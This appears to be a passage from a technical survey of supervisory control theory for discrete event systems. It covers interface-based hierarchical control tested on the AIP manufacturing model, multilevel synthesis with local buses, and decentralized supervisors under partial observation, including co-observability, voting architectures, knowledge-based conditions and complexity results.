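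Suppose the high level is a conveyor with four states. When a part arrives, the conveyor requests polishing. It moves the part on after "complete" and requests polishing again after "error". Only the state without a part is marked.

### Interface consistency

A system is interface consistent if it has six properties. Two describe the architecture: the subsystems share only requests and answers, and the interface is a command-pair interface. Each of the other four concerns one subsystem and the interface.

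The high level must accept every answer that the interface allows. If H is the high level running together with I, and I ignores high-level events, the condition is

L(H)A ∩ L(I) ⊆ L(H).

This is the controllability condition with answers in place of uncontrollable events, so existing programs can check it. It rules out a conveyor that has a next step for "complete" but none for "error".

The low level must likewise accept every request that the interface allows. Suppose the cell needs cleaning after an error before it can take another part. The interface allows "start" right after "error", so the check fails. The engineer can either have the cell clean itself before it answers or add a third state to the interface, entered after "error", where the only possible request is "clean".

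After a request, the low level must also be able to reach every answer that the interface allows, using only low-level events. If the low level has generated s, and the interface then allows request ρ followed by answer α, there must be a string l of low-level events such that the low level can generate sρlα. This rules out a cell so worn that it can only answer "error". With such a cell, the conveyor would retry forever, but a check of the conveyor with the interface would find no blocking, because the interface allows "complete" after every "start". The condition applies only at the moment of the request, so some answers may become impossible once the cell has begun work.

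Finally, whenever no request is waiting, the low level must be able to reach a marked state through low-level events alone. Suppose the cell sent the answer "complete" while its polishing arm was still extended, which is an unmarked state, and retracted the arm only during the next job. If no other part arrived, the cell would never reach a marked state.

### Why checking each level is enough

Leduc and colleagues prove that the whole system is nonblocking if it is interface consistent and each subsystem is nonblocking when it runs with the interface. The proof starts from any string the system can generate and builds a continuation that completes a task at both levels.

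The first step is to finish any job in progress. If a request is waiting, the low level has a continuation that ends in a state marked in both the low level and the interface. The interface is unmarked until the answer arrives, so this continuation must begin with low-level events followed by an answer. The high level cannot disable the low-level events and must accept the answer, so the system can always reach a point where no request is waiting.

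From there, the high level running with the interface has a continuation t that ends in a marked state and contains requests, answers and high-level events, but no low-level events. The low level accepts each request in t and can then reach the answer that comes next in t. Inserting the necessary low-level events turns t into a string that the whole system can generate. No request is waiting at the end of t, so the low level can then reach a marked state by itself while the high level stays in its marked state.

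The current job has to finish first because the low level's answer may already be determined. For example, if the polishing cell has already spoiled a part, a continuation that relies on the answer "complete" is no longer possible for that job.

Controllability also reduces to one check per level. At the low level, the interface counts as part of the supervisor, and the two together must be controllable with respect to the low-level plant. At the high level, the interface counts as part of the plant, and the high-level supervisor must be controllable with respect to the high-level plant and interface combined.

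Suppose the whole plant can generate an uncontrollable event next. The low-level condition ensures that neither the low-level supervisor nor the interface blocks it. The event is therefore possible in the high-level plant combined with the interface, so the high-level supervisor must allow it too.

Treating the interface as part of the high-level plant avoids false alarms. In the polishing example, "complete" is uncontrollable. Unless the conveyor's model includes the interface or something equivalent, it allows "complete" to occur at any time, even before a part arrives. Leduc and colleagues give an example in which, without the interface, the largest controllable sublanguage at the high level would contain no strings.

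### A factory with seven interfaces

The second part of the same work, *Hierarchical Interface-Based Supervisory Control* (Leduc, Lawford and Wonham, 2005), extended the method to any number of low-level subsystems, each with its own interface. The engineer checks each subsystem with its interface, and the high level with all the interfaces at once. Ten polishing cells could have 7¹⁰ joint states, about 282 million, but their interfaces could have only 2¹⁰, or 1,024. This reduction depends on the interfaces being small, and Leduc and colleagues recommend making each at least an order of magnitude smaller than its subsystem.

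The method was tested on a model of the Atelier Inter-établissement de Productique (AIP), an automated manufacturing system. Pallets travel on a central conveyor loop and four external loops, with a transport unit between the central loop and each external one. Robots at three assembly stations work on the pallets. Two of the stations can break down, and the third then takes over their work. The requirements include the order of assembly tasks, the routes of two types of pallet, and the order in which pallets leave. The model has one high-level subsystem and seven low-level ones, one for each station and transport unit.

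The model contains 181 automata, and Leduc and colleagues estimate that under supervision it has at most 2.9 × 10²¹ states. The interface checks all succeeded, taking a total of 25 minutes and 760 megabytes of memory on a 750-megahertz computer. A standard check of the whole system quickly ran out of memory.

The interfaces only doubled the number of high-level states, though they could have multiplied it by 8,192. Adding the interface to one assembly station reduced the number of states from 1,795 to 120, because the interface excludes many request sequences that the station's own model permits.

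The figure of 2.9 × 10²¹ is the product of the eight subsystems' state counts, and the number of reachable states is probably much smaller. Flordal and Malik's compositional program also checked a model of the AIP, with 117 automata, in about six seconds and without prescribed interfaces. The models differ, so the times are not directly comparable, but a system of this kind can sometimes be checked without a restricted architecture.

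### Designing the interface

*Hierarchical Interface-Based Supervisory Control of a Flexible Manufacturing System* (Leduc, Lawford and Dai, 2006) shows how much work went into the interfaces of the AIP design. One transport unit needs information about which assembly stations are down, but it cannot observe them. The designers therefore gave it four versions of the same request, for when both stations are working, the first is down, the second is down, or both are down. The high level allows only the version that matches the current situation, much as a program passes a parameter to a function.

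An existing model of a pallet gate at the third station also had to be split, because the high level needed the event of a pallet arriving, while the station needed the event of the pallet leaving. In the new design, the request to process a pallet can occur only after the pallet arrives, and the pallet can leave the gate only after that request. This preserves the order of the events without making the station's internal events depend directly on events outside it.

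The designers built all the supervisors by hand and revised any subsystem that failed a check until it passed. Leduc, Dai and Song (2009) later automated part of this process with a synthesis method, though engineers still have to provide the interfaces. They also developed a version that uses binary decision diagrams. According to Song, programs that list every state could handle subsystems of only about a million to ten million states in a gigabyte of memory. With decision diagrams, Leduc and colleagues handled a level with up to 10¹⁵ states in less than 160 megabytes, as part of an extended AIP model with up to about 10³⁰ states.

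The result can be maximally permissive only among systems that use those interfaces. Suppose two polishing cells share an acid bath that only one may use at a time. A single supervisor for the whole system could let one cell polish while the other dips. With the interfaces above, the high level cannot observe or disable dipping, and neither cell can observe the other. To be safe, the high level must withhold the second "start" until the first cell has answered, so the cells never work at the same time. Separate requests for dipping and polishing would allow some overlap but enlarge the interface, and the computational saving disappears as the interface approaches the size of the cell.

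The local conditions are also stricter than necessary. A system may work correctly and still fail them because its interface lists an unused answer that the low level cannot produce. Deleting the answer fixes this case, but other failures may force the engineer to change a design that was already safe and nonblocking.

A coordinator added afterwards needs no interface designed in advance, and with suitable abstractions it loses no permissiveness. But it depends on the behaviour of all the parts it coordinates, so changing one part may require computing new abstractions and a new coordinator. With fixed interfaces, a change inside a low-level subsystem requires repeating only that subsystem's checks, as long as its interface stays the same. Leduc and colleagues suggest that a manufacturer could sell a machine with a verified model and interface, leaving the customer to design and check only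 the high level.

### Interfaces without requests and answers

Many systems do not fit a pattern of requests and answers. Malik and Leduc therefore allow any automaton as an interface, provided it is at least as likely to cause conflict as the subsystem it represents. The precise condition is a one-way version of conflict equivalence. Let G be the subsystem, including the interfaces of any subsystems below it, with all its internal events hidden. Then I is a valid interface if, for every automaton T,

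I ‖ T nonblocking implies G ‖ T nonblocking.

This lets the engineer check the next level with I in place of G. If that level passes, putting G back cannot introduce blocking. The same argument applies at each level of a hierarchy of any depth, and if the interface at the top is nonblocking, so is the whole system. Controllability follows if each local supervisor is also controllable with respect to its own plant combined with the interfaces directly below it.

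A valid interface always exists, because G can serve as its own interface, whereas natural projection may require the engineer to expose additional events to obtain the observer property. But G is usually too large to be a useful interface, and checking a smaller one may take exponential time. Malik and Leduc applied the method to a three-level model of the AIP with 209 automata in 13 subsystems. The model has more than 10⁸ reachable states, and checking it whole failed with both explicit state lists and binary decision diagrams.

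The main bottleneck of the two-level method is that the high level must run with every interface at once and can still grow exponentially with the number of interfaces. Additional levels address this. *Modular Requirements for Hierarchical Interface-Based Supervisory Control with Multiple Levels*, by Hill, Cury and colleagues, also gives local conditions for deeper hierarchies and relaxes some of the original interface conditions.

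### Grouping components by their dependencies

Multilevel synthesis arranges the components in a tree without requiring engineers to design interfaces. Each node is a small synthesis problem with some of the plant components and some of the requirements. The engineer synthesizes a supervisor for each node, and all the supervisors run together.

The requirements determine the tree. A program builds a matrix M with a row for each component and a column for each requirement, and enters 1 wherever the requirement refers to the component. The product M·Mᵀ gives the number of requirements that each pair of components shares. For example, if two requirements connect a robot to a press and one connects the robot to a table, the entries are 2 for robot and press, 1 for robot and table, and 0 for press and table. A clustering algorithm would tend to group the robot with the press first and add the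 table one level up.

The combined supervisors are always safe and controllable. If the requirements are closed, the supervisors are also maximally permissive and cannot conflict, for the same reason as ordinary modular supervisors. For other requirements, the engineer still has to check for conflict, and this check ran out of memory for the Eerste Heinenoord Tunnel.

Some components have dependencies throughout the system. Baubekova, Goorden and colleagues (2025), in *Supervisory control synthesis for multilevel DES with local buses*, call such a component a bus, after the shared communication line in a computer. A bus can lead the algorithm to group otherwise unrelated components into the same synthesis problem. Suppose a bus and four other components have ten states each, and every requirement connects the bus to only one of the others. If the algorithm puts all five in one group, synthesis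 may have to consider 100,000 joint states. Four separate problems, each with its own copy of the bus model, would have 100 states each.

Earlier work by Goorden and colleagues searched for a bus only at the top of the tree, while the new method also searches for local buses inside each group. It sets the bus aside, groups the remaining components, then moves each requirement as far down the tree as possible. A requirement that refers to the bus and only one other group moves into that group, along with a copy of the bus model. Each requirement ends up in exactly one problem, but a component may appear in several.

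Baubekova and colleagues first tried the method on part of a production cell with six components and 12 requirements. One arm of its robot appeared in every synthesis problem. Treating that arm as a global bus made matters worse. The robot itself also had many dependencies, so nearly all the other components ended up in one problem, whose supervisor had 125,516 states. They then looked for a bus within that problem and found the robot. Making it a local bus split the problem into much smaller ones.

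The second test used the six-station training line on which Goorden and colleagues had tried their dependency graphs. A single supervisor for the line would have about 2.2 × 10²⁵ states. The table gives the total number of states in all the supervisors under each method:

| | Production cell | Training line |
|---|---|---|
| **No bus** | 18,118 | 50,638 |
| **Global bus** | 125,880 | about 260,000 |
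| **Local buses** | 5,089 | 7,393 |

Local buses reduced the total by a factor of about 3.6 for the cell and 6.8 for the line, compared with the trees without a bus. The number of supervisors for the line rose from 24 to 50, but the largest ones became much smaller.

These are only two examples, and the user must tune several of the clustering algorithm's parameters by hand. Baubekova and colleagues report the number of states but no computation times, and no conflict check for the 50 supervisors.

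## Supervisors that each see only some events

Engineers usually split a supervisor to save computation, but in a communication network the split comes from the system itself. One supervisor runs at the sender and another at the receiver, and neither can observe everything that happens at the other end. In decentralized supervision, each supervisor observes and controls only some of the events. Part of the difficulty arises even with a single supervisor, if it cannot observe every event.

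### One supervisor with missing sensors

Let P be the natural projection that erases the events a supervisor cannot observe. Formally, a closed requirement K is observable if, for all strings s and s′ in K with P(s) = P(s′) and every controllable event σ,

sσ ∈ K and s′σ ∈ L(G) together imply s′σ ∈ K.

Ramadge and Wonham report that, for a nonempty closed K ⊆ L(G), a supervisor that acts only on its own observations can achieve exactly K if and only if K is controllable and observable. After each observation, this supervisor enables an event σ if at least one string of K with that observation can continue with σ and stay in K. Observability ensures that σ doesn't lead out of K after any other string of K with the same observation, so the supervisor never has to enable an event after one string and disable it after another that looks the same.

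A sensor may also confuse two events. Wonham and colleagues note that such problems are equivalent to ones in which the supervisor either observes an event or misses it.

If K is controllable but not observable, the designer has to choose a smaller language, and there may be no best choice. Suppose a laser stands in a room with one door. A supervisor can disable the event u (someone enters) by locking the door, and it can also disable the event c (the laser fires). The door has no sensor, so the supervisor cannot observe u. The plant can generate ε, u, c and uc, and the laser must not fire after someone has entered, so K = {ε, u, c}. K is not observable, because c is legal at the start and illegal after u, and the supervisor observes nothing in either case.

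The designer can lock the door and let the laser fire, which gives {ε, c}, or leave the door unlocked and keep the laser off, which gives {ε, u}. Both languages are observable, and neither contains the other. Their union is K, which no supervisor can achieve. Wonham and colleagues add that asking for any maximal solution doesn't help much, because a designer generally doesn't know where to look for one.

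Normality, the stronger condition that coordination control uses, avoids this problem by ruling out some of the choices. Under normality, the supervisor cannot disable an unobservable event, so it cannot lock the door, and the largest normal sublanguage of K is {ε, u}.

The designer can sometimes avoid this loss by changing the model. *Maximal Solutions in Decentralized Supervisory Control* (Overkamp and van Schuppen, 2000) describes a method for events that a supervisor can disable but not observe. An implementation usually disables such an event with a flag, so the designer can model setting and clearing the flag as observable, controllable events and make the original event uncontrollable. In the laser room, the flag is the lock. If the door starts out locked, the best supervisor lets the laser fire only until the door is first unlocked. Both options now belong to one language, and whoever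 operates the lock chooses between them while the system runs.

### What normality costs on a railway

Ramadge and Wonham illustrate partial observation with a one-way track of four sections from station A to station B. Two vehicles travel along it and must never be in the same section at the same time. Stoplights control entry to sections 1, 2 and 4, and detectors report every move except entry to section 2.

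With full observation, the best supervisor allows 30 combinations of positions. The largest controllable and normal language allows 26. Under this language, the second vehicle waits at A until the first enters section 4, then may go as far as section 3, where it waits until the first reaches B. The supervisor never uses the light before section 2, because it cannot observe the event that light controls.

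A supervisor that uses the light before section 2 can allow more combinations. It can let the second vehicle into section 1 as soon as the first enters section 3, and keep that light red until the first enters section 4. This needs no detector at section 2, because the second vehicle cannot pass the red light. The supervisor allows 28 combinations, and its behaviour is observable but not normal. It cannot allow the other two, in which the first vehicle is in section 2 and the second in section 1, because it cannot detect when the first vehicle leaves section 1.

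Wonham and colleagues recommend relative observability, which is strictly stronger than observability and strictly weaker than normality. It compares each string with strings from a fixed reference language that look the same to the supervisor, including strings the supervisor will prevent. Like normality, it has a largest solution, but it lets a supervisor disable events it cannot observe.

### Two supervisors and one event

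Suppose supervisor 1 observes event a, supervisor 2 observes event b, and both can observe and disable event c. Events a and b are uncontrollable, and at most one of them occurs. Event c may occur first, after a, or after b, and no event follows c.

Two requirements on c lead to opposite results:

| Events so far | Supervisor 1 has observed | Supervisor 2 has observed | c in the first case | c in the second case |
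|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | nothing | nothing | legal | illegal |
| a | a | nothing | illegal | legal |
| b | nothing | b | illegal | legal |

A single supervisor that observed both a and b could enforce either requirement. The question is what two supervisors can enforce when they cannot share their observations.

In the first case, each supervisor can disable c after its own event and enable it otherwise. After a, supervisor 1 disables c, but supervisor 2 leaves it enabled because it cannot tell whether anything has happened. After b, supervisor 2 disables c and supervisor 1 leaves it enabled. If c can occur only when both supervisors enable it, they enforce the requirement exactly. This rule for combining decisions is called the conjunctive architecture, and modular supervisors with full information follow it too.

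In general, the conjunctive architecture works if, whenever an event must be disabled, at least one supervisor that controls it can tell so. Let Pᵢ be the projection onto the events that supervisor i observes. A language K is co-observable if, for every s in K̄ and every controllable event σ with sσ ∈ L(G) and sσ ∉ K̄, some supervisor i that controls σ satisfies the following condition:

there is no s′ in K̄ with Pᵢ(s′) = Pᵢ(s) and s′σ ∈ K̄.

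After any string in K̄ that this supervisor cannot distinguish from s, σ is illegal or impossible, so disabling σ does not block any legal behavior. Different supervisors may be responsible for disabling σ after different strings.

If K is a nonempty sublanguage of Lₘ(G), nonblocking supervisors can together achieve exactly K if and only if K is controllable and co-observable and satisfies the marking equation K = K̄ ∩ Lₘ(G). Schmidt states the theorem in this form, for any number of supervisors, in *Advanced Topics in Supervisory Control for Discrete Event Systems*. Overkamp and van Schuppen credit the first such condition to Cieslak and colleagues, who published it in 1988 and applied it to a communication protocol. If the supervisors may also decide which strings count as complete, a further clause in the definition of co-observability replaces the marking equation. It requires that at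 least one supervisor can tell when a string that completes a task in the plant does not complete one in K.

The proof follows the first case. Suppose co-observability fails for s and σ. Then for each supervisor that controls σ, K̄ contains a string that the supervisor cannot distinguish from s and after which σ must remain enabled. The supervisor must therefore enable σ after s too, so σ can occur and lead out of K̄. Now suppose co-observability holds, and let each supervisor disable an event it controls exactly when that event would be illegal or impossible after every string in K̄ that matches its observations. No supervisor then disables a legal event, because the actual string is one of those matching strings. Each illegal controllable event is disabled by at least one supervisor, and controllability rules out illegal uncontrollable events.

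Schmidt points out two special cases. If one supervisor observes every event and controls all the controllable ones, and the others observe nothing, co-observability reduces to observability. If no two supervisors control the same event, K only has to be observable for each supervisor with respect to the events it controls. The supervisors can then help each other only by restricting different events, so sharing control of an event is useful when different supervisors see the evidence for disabling it in different situations.

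### When nobody can tell that an event is illegal

In the second case, c is illegal only at the start. Supervisor 1 does not observe b, so it cannot distinguish the start from the situation after b, when c is legal. Supervisor 2 likewise cannot distinguish the start from the situation after a. The requirement is therefore not co-observable. If both supervisors leave c enabled until they observe something, c can occur at the start. If supervisor 1 disables c until it observes a, it prevents the illegal event but also prevents c after b.

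The disjunctive architecture solves the problem by reversing the rule, so that an event can occur if at least one supervisor that controls it enables it. Both supervisors now keep c disabled at the start. Supervisor 1 enables c after observing event a, and supervisor 2 enables it after observing event b.

The corresponding condition, disjunctive co-observability, requires that whenever a controllable event σ is legal after a string s in K̄ (that is, sσ ∈ K̄), some supervisor that controls σ can determine that it is safe. This means that σ must not be possible but illegal after any string in K̄ that gives that supervisor the same observations as s. *Relative Coobservability in Decentralized Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (2016) cites the matching existence theorem, in which this condition replaces conjunctive co-observability and the other two conditions stay the same.

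The disjunctive rule fails in the first case. At least one supervisor has to enable c at the start. If supervisor 1 does, it also wrongly enables c after b, since it has observed nothing either time. If supervisor 2 does, it wrongly enables c after a for the same reason. So neither form of co-observability implies the other. In the conjunctive architecture, a supervisor that cannot tell whether to enable an event leaves it enabled and relies on another supervisor to disable it if necessary. The default is reversed in the disjunctive architecture, where the supervisor relies on another to enable the event.

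The choice of rule also changes the effect of a supervisor's mistake. Under the conjunctive rule, a supervisor that wrongly disables an event can cause blocking but cannot make the system violate a safety requirement. Under the disjunctive rule, a supervisor that wrongly enables an event can cause a violation even if every other supervisor decides correctly. Safety requirements were easy to add one by one because joint behaviour was the intersection of what each supervisor allows alone, and that result holds only for the conjunctive rule.

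Different events may need different rules. Suppose the plant has another shared event d that can occur wherever c can, and nothing follows it. If c is illegal after a and after b, and d is illegal only at the start, the conjunctive rule fails for d and the disjunctive rule fails for c. In *A general architecture for decentralized supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, Lafortune and Yoo (2002) solve this by choosing the rule separately for each controllable event. In this example, c occurs only if both supervisors enable it, while d needs only one of them to enable it.

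One rule per event is still not always enough. Suppose both supervisors observe an event m that may occur before anything else. The first case applies to c if m has not occurred, and the second applies if it has. Then c needs a different rule after m. Researchers have addressed this problem by letting supervisors make conditional decisions.

### Behaviour between a minimum and a maximum

An engineer can often accept any behaviour that includes everything in a language A and nothing outside a language E, rather than requiring one exact language. *Think globally, act locally* (Rudie and Wonham, 1992) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for decentralized supervisors to keep behaviour within such a range. If finite automata can represent A and E, one can test the condition and, if it holds, compute the supervisors.

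Under the conjunctive rule, the intersection of closed co-observable languages is co-observable. If σ is illegal after s in the intersection, it is illegal after s in at least one of the languages, say K₁. Some supervisor can then rule out σ from its own observations, because no string of K₁ that looks like s to it allows σ. The same holds for the intersection, which contains only strings of K₁. Intersection also preserves controllability for closed languages, so there is a smallest closed, controllable and co-observable language that contains A. The range problem has a solution exactly when this language lies within E.

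In the second case with event c, the largest acceptable behaviour is E = {ε, a, b, ac, bc}. If the minimum A equals E, the conjunctive architecture has no solution, because any co-observable language that contains both ac and bc also contains c. If A = {ε, a, b, ac}, there is a solution in which supervisor 1 enables c only after a and supervisor 2 always enables it. By symmetry, there is also a solution for A = {ε, a, b, bc}. Both solutions are maximal, and neither contains the other.

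A designer who would accept either solution cannot express this well with a minimum A. Putting ac in A excludes the second solution, and putting bc in A excludes the first. If A contains neither, the smallest solution never allows c.

Overkamp and van Schuppen find the same difficulty in the alternating bit protocol, which sends messages reliably over an unreliable line by attaching a 0 or a 1 to each message. The first message may carry either bit, but the protocol has to pick one and disable the other, so a minimum that includes one option rules out the other. The only minimum that leaves both open is the empty language, and the smallest solution for it is useless.

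Overkamp and van Schuppen therefore look for maximal solutions directly and describe them using game theory. Two supervisors form a maximal solution exactly when they are a strong Nash equilibrium, meaning that no group of players can do better by changing their strategies together. They give a procedure that searches for a Nash equilibrium, but it may never stop. They also acknowledge that a maximal solution may be bad, since it might allow many unimportant strings and forbid the important ones.

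Another approach replaces co-observability with a stronger condition that is preserved under unions, as normality is for a single supervisor. Rudie and Wonham proposed one such condition, strong decomposability, but Overkamp and van Schuppen show that a language with this property is normal for each supervisor separately, so either supervisor could achieve it alone.

*Relative Coobservability in Decentralized Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* extends relative observability to several supervisors, which again gives a largest solution. But the extended condition implies local observability, under which the language must be observable for each supervisor by itself. This is too strict in the first case with event c. Supervisor 1 would have to make the same decision about c at the start and after b. Since c is illegal after b, no locally observable solution ever allows c. The conjunctive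 architecture enforces the requirement exactly by letting each supervisor rely on the other.

*On the synthesis of safe control policies in decentralized control* uses the architecture where each event has its own rule. It starts from an earlier control law and improves each supervisor's estimate of the states the system may be in. The new estimate takes into account the supervisor's own past decisions, which rule out some strings. If a safety condition holds, the supervisors allow at least as much as they did under the earlier law.

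### Testing co-observability with one automaton

The definition of co-observability refers to infinitely many strings, but Rudie and Willems (1993), in *The Computational Complexity of Decentralized Discrete-Event Control Problems*, check it by searching a finite automaton for a counterexample. For two supervisors, they build this automaton, M, from automata for the plant G and a closed requirement E. A counterexample consists of the actual string s, a string s′ that looks the same as s to supervisor 1, a string s″ that looks the same as s to supervisor 2, and an event σ that the plant can generate after s but the requirement forbids there. The requirement must allow σ after s′ if supervisor 1 controls σ, and after s″ if supervisor 2 controls σ.

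Each ordinary state of M has four parts:

- the state of E after s′
- the state of E after s″
- the state of E after s
- the state of G after s

The transitions of M ensure that s and s′ look the same to supervisor 1, and that s and s″ look the same to supervisor 2. If neither supervisor observes an event, any of the three strings may take it alone. If only supervisor 1 observes it, s and s′ must take it together, while s″ may take it at another time or not at all. If only supervisor 2 observes it, s and s″ must take it together, and s′ may take it at another time or not at all. If both observe it, all three strings must take it together. M enters a final state when some event σ completes a counterexample, so the requirement is co-observable exactly when M cannot reach that state.

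In the second case with event c, M finds a counterexample in three steps. First s′ takes b, which supervisor 1 cannot observe. Then s″ takes a, which supervisor 2 cannot observe, while s is still empty. The plant can now generate c after s, where the requirement forbids it, but the requirement allows c after both s′ and s″. In the first case, the requirement forbids c only after a and after b. If s is a, then s′ must also be a, because supervisor 1 observes a. The requirement forbids c after s′, so M cannot reach its final state. The same argument applies to b with supervisor 2.

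With Rudie and Willems's definition of the transitions, the search also detects violations of controllability. If neither supervisor controls σ, there are no conditions on s′ and s″, and M enters its final state whenever the plant can generate σ and the requirement forbids it. A requirement that passes the test is therefore both controllable and co-observable.

If G has m states and E has n, M has at most n³m + 1 states, so the test takes polynomial time. An earlier procedure by Rudie and Wonham took exponential time. M can still be large. If the plant and the requirement have a thousand states each, it could have about 10¹² states. Each additional supervisor needs another copy of E to track the string that it confuses with s. For k supervisors the bound is nᵏ⁺¹m + 1, which is polynomial for any fixed k but exponential in k.

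A different method is unlikely to avoid this growth, because *Deciding Co-observability is PSPACE-Complete* (2003) proves that deciding co-observability is PSPACE-complete when the number of supervisors is unrestricted. The hardness proof is a reduction from deciding whether deterministic automata B₁, …, Bₖ accept a common string, which is also used to show that checking for conflict is hard.

A small construction connects co-observability to the question of whether the automata B₁, …, Bₖ accept a common string. The plant generates a string w, either directly or after one of k special events e₁, …, eₖ. Supervisor i observes everything except eᵢ, and all the supervisors control an event c that may follow w. If no special event has occurred, c is illegal. After eᵢw, c is legal if Bᵢ accepts w and impossible otherwise. Supervisor i cannot distinguish w from eᵢw, so if Bᵢ accepts w, it cannot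 tell that c is illegal after w alone. If every automaton accepts w, no supervisor can tell that c is illegal, but if some automaton rejects w, the corresponding supervisor can. The requirement is therefore co-observable if and only if the automata have no string in common.

Yin (2026) notes in *Decentralized Decision-Making for Finite-State Systems over Finite Alphabets is Undecidable* that one can check the conditions for both the disjunctive rule and the architecture with one rule per event in time polynomial in the size of the plant, but that doing so is PSPACE-hard in the number of supervisors.

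### A supervisor may be much larger than its plant

Supervisors can be hard to build even when they are known to exist. *On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems* (Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows this with an example that has only one supervisor. The plant starts with an event that the supervisor cannot observe, which selects a number i from 1 to n and a value, 0 or 1. The plant then generates n observable bits, of which the i-th equals the selected value and the others are arbitrary. It then reveals i and generates one more bit, which the supervisor must ensure equals the selected value.

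The supervisor can do this by storing all n bits and looking up the i-th one when it learns i. It needs at least 2ⁿ states, because if two different strings of bits left it in the same state, it would make the same decision after both, which would be wrong for one of them when i is a position where they differ. The plant needs only on the order of n² states. For n = 20, a plant with fewer than a thousand states requires a supervisor with more than a million. Tsitsiklis also gives a polynomial-time test for observability, so one can quickly show that a supervisor exists even when it is too large to write down as an automaton. Rudie and Willems conclude that no polynomial-time algorithm can construct decentralized supervisors in general, since a single supervisor is a special case of the decentralized problem.

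The range problem is harder still. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a solution exists, even for one supervisor. In Tsitsiklis's proof, the plant selects one clause of a logical formula unobserved and then generates a truth assignment for the formula's variables. The supervisor has to determine which clause was selected in order to obey the maximum later. It can do so by disabling a certain event, which forces the plant to generate a more revealing one instead. Under the minimum, the supervisor may do this only if the assignment makes some clause false, so it can always succeed only if no assignment satisfies the formula. The designer therefore has to consider how disabling an event affects what the supervisor can observe afterwards. This choice doesn't arise when the designer specifies an exact language, because the language already determines which legal events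 must stay enabled.

The problem is also hard when the only requirement is to avoid deadlock. Tsitsiklis proves that it is PSPACE-hard to decide whether a supervisor with partial observation can keep a plant from reaching a state with no enabled events.

### When local design loses nothing

Feng Lin and Wonham studied requirements that refer only to events one supervisor observes. The designer can then project the plant onto those events and synthesize the supervisor on this smaller model with the ordinary algorithm for full observation. Ramadge and Wonham describe when the result is as permissive as a supervisor that observes and controls everything.

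Let K be the largest controllable language that satisfies the requirement on the whole plant, and let P be the projection that keeps only the events the local supervisor observes. The local supervisor controls the controllable events among those it observes. For closed requirements, it achieves all of K if and only if K is normal with respect to P.

Suppose K is controllable and normal, and an uncontrollable event σ can occur in the local model after the projection P(s) of some string s in K. Then σ can occur in the full plant after some string t with P(t) = P(s). By normality t is in K, and by controllability tσ is too. The projection of K is therefore controllable in the local model, and local synthesis finds a language at least that large. Conversely, a local supervisor makes the same decisions after strings with the same projection and never disables an event it cannot observe, so any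 language it achieves is normal.

Suppose a machine takes a workpiece (α, controllable) and later delivers it (β, uncontrollable) to a buffer with one slot. A local supervisor at the buffer observes deliveries and removals but not α. In its model, a second delivery may follow the first at any moment, so it cannot prevent an overflow. A global supervisor, which observes the whole system, would disable α while the buffer is full. K is not normal because this requires disabling an event that the local supervisor cannot observe. If the local supervisor can also observe and disable α, it achieves the same behaviour as the global one.

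Checking directly whether K is normal requires computing K on the whole plant, which local design should avoid. Ramadge and Wonham mention sufficient conditions for normality that do not require this computation.

If every local supervisor passes this test for its own requirement, their conjunction is the best possible supervisor for all the requirements together. In the first case with event c, for example, the requirement combines "no c after a", which supervisor 1 can enforce from its own observations, with "no c after b", which supervisor 2 can enforce. In the second case, c must come after a or b. This requirement doesn't split into local ones, because either event alone makes c legal and neither supervisor observes both.

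## Other voting rules, communication and undecidability

The conjunctive and disjunctive rules each fix in advance what happens when no supervisor is certain about an event, but the right default can change while the system runs. This was the difficulty in the example with event m. Supervisor 1 observes a, supervisor 2 observes b, and both observe m and control c. At most one of a and b occurs. Without m, c is legal at the start and illegal after a or b. After m, c is illegal until a or b follows.

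### Conditional votes

In 2004, Tae-Sic Yoo and Stéphane Lafortune extended the theory to cover such problems by adding conditional decisions, such as "disable if nobody enables". In *Do What You Know* (2021), Ritsuka and Rudie describe a version with four votes. "On" enables the event and "off" disables it, whatever weaker votes the other supervisors cast. "Weak off" disables the event unless another supervisor votes "on". The fourth vote is to abstain, and if all the supervisors abstain, the event stays enabled. A supervisor votes "on" or "off" only when it is certain, so these two votes are never cast together.

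With these votes, the two supervisors can enforce the requirement on c:

| Events so far | c | Supervisor 1 | Supervisor 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | legal | abstain | abstain | enabled |
| a | illegal | off | abstain | disabled |
| b | illegal | abstain | off | disabled |
| m | illegal | weak off | weak off | disabled |
| ma | legal | on | weak off | enabled |
| mb | legal | weak off | on | enabled |

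After m alone, supervisor 1 cannot rule out that b has occurred and made c legal. If b had occurred, supervisor 2 would have observed it and would vote "on", so supervisor 1 can vote "weak off" without blocking a legal event. Without m, the same vote would be wrong. At the start c is legal, but neither supervisor is certain of this, so neither would vote "on".

### What each supervisor knows

This reasoning depends on what one supervisor can infer about another. Ricker and Rudie (2000), in *Know Means No*, had earlier studied the simpler case in which each supervisor relies only on its own observations. They used a logic of knowledge that computer scientists had developed for distributed systems. A supervisor "knows" a fact if the fact is true after every string that matches the supervisor's observations. Under the conjunctive rule, supervisors can achieve a closed requirement if, whenever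 an event is possible but illegal, at least one supervisor that controls the event knows that it is illegal. This condition restates co-observability and covers controllability, since no supervisor controls an uncontrollable event.

Ricker and Rudie first considered a stronger condition, that some supervisor must always know whether an event is legal, which is more than is needed. Before a, b or m occurs in the example above, neither supervisor knows that c is legal, but c stays enabled because neither knows that it is illegal. Under this policy, which the title of their paper refers to, a supervisor disables an event if it knows that the event is illegal and enables it otherwise.

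Conditional votes require knowledge about knowledge. In the four-vote version, whenever a controllable event is possible but illegal, some supervisor that controls it must know that, if the event were legal, a supervisor that controls it would know that it was legal. A supervisor that knows the event is illegal meets this condition automatically. After m alone, supervisor 1 meets it without knowing that the event is illegal, by relying on what supervisor 2 would know after mb.

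Ritsuka and Rudie corrected an earlier form of this condition, published by Ricker and Rudie in 2007, which required correct decisions even after illegal strings. Suppose a supervisor observes nothing and controls c and d, where d is always illegal and c is legal at the start but illegal after d. The supervisor only has to disable d and leave c enabled. This solution fails the 2007 condition because the supervisor would not know to disable c after d, although d never occurs under supervision. Ritsuka and Rudie therefore count only legal strings as possibilities. They also rewrite the condition so that each line corresponds to one vote, which makes it easier to see what information is missing when a requirement fails.

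### Longer chains of inference

One level of inference is not always enough. For example, there may be a chain of strings s₀, s₁, s₂, … after which c is alternately illegal and legal. Supervisor 1 cannot tell s₀ from s₁, s₂ from s₃, and so on. Supervisor 2 recognizes s₀ but cannot tell s₁ from s₂, s₃ from s₄, and so on.

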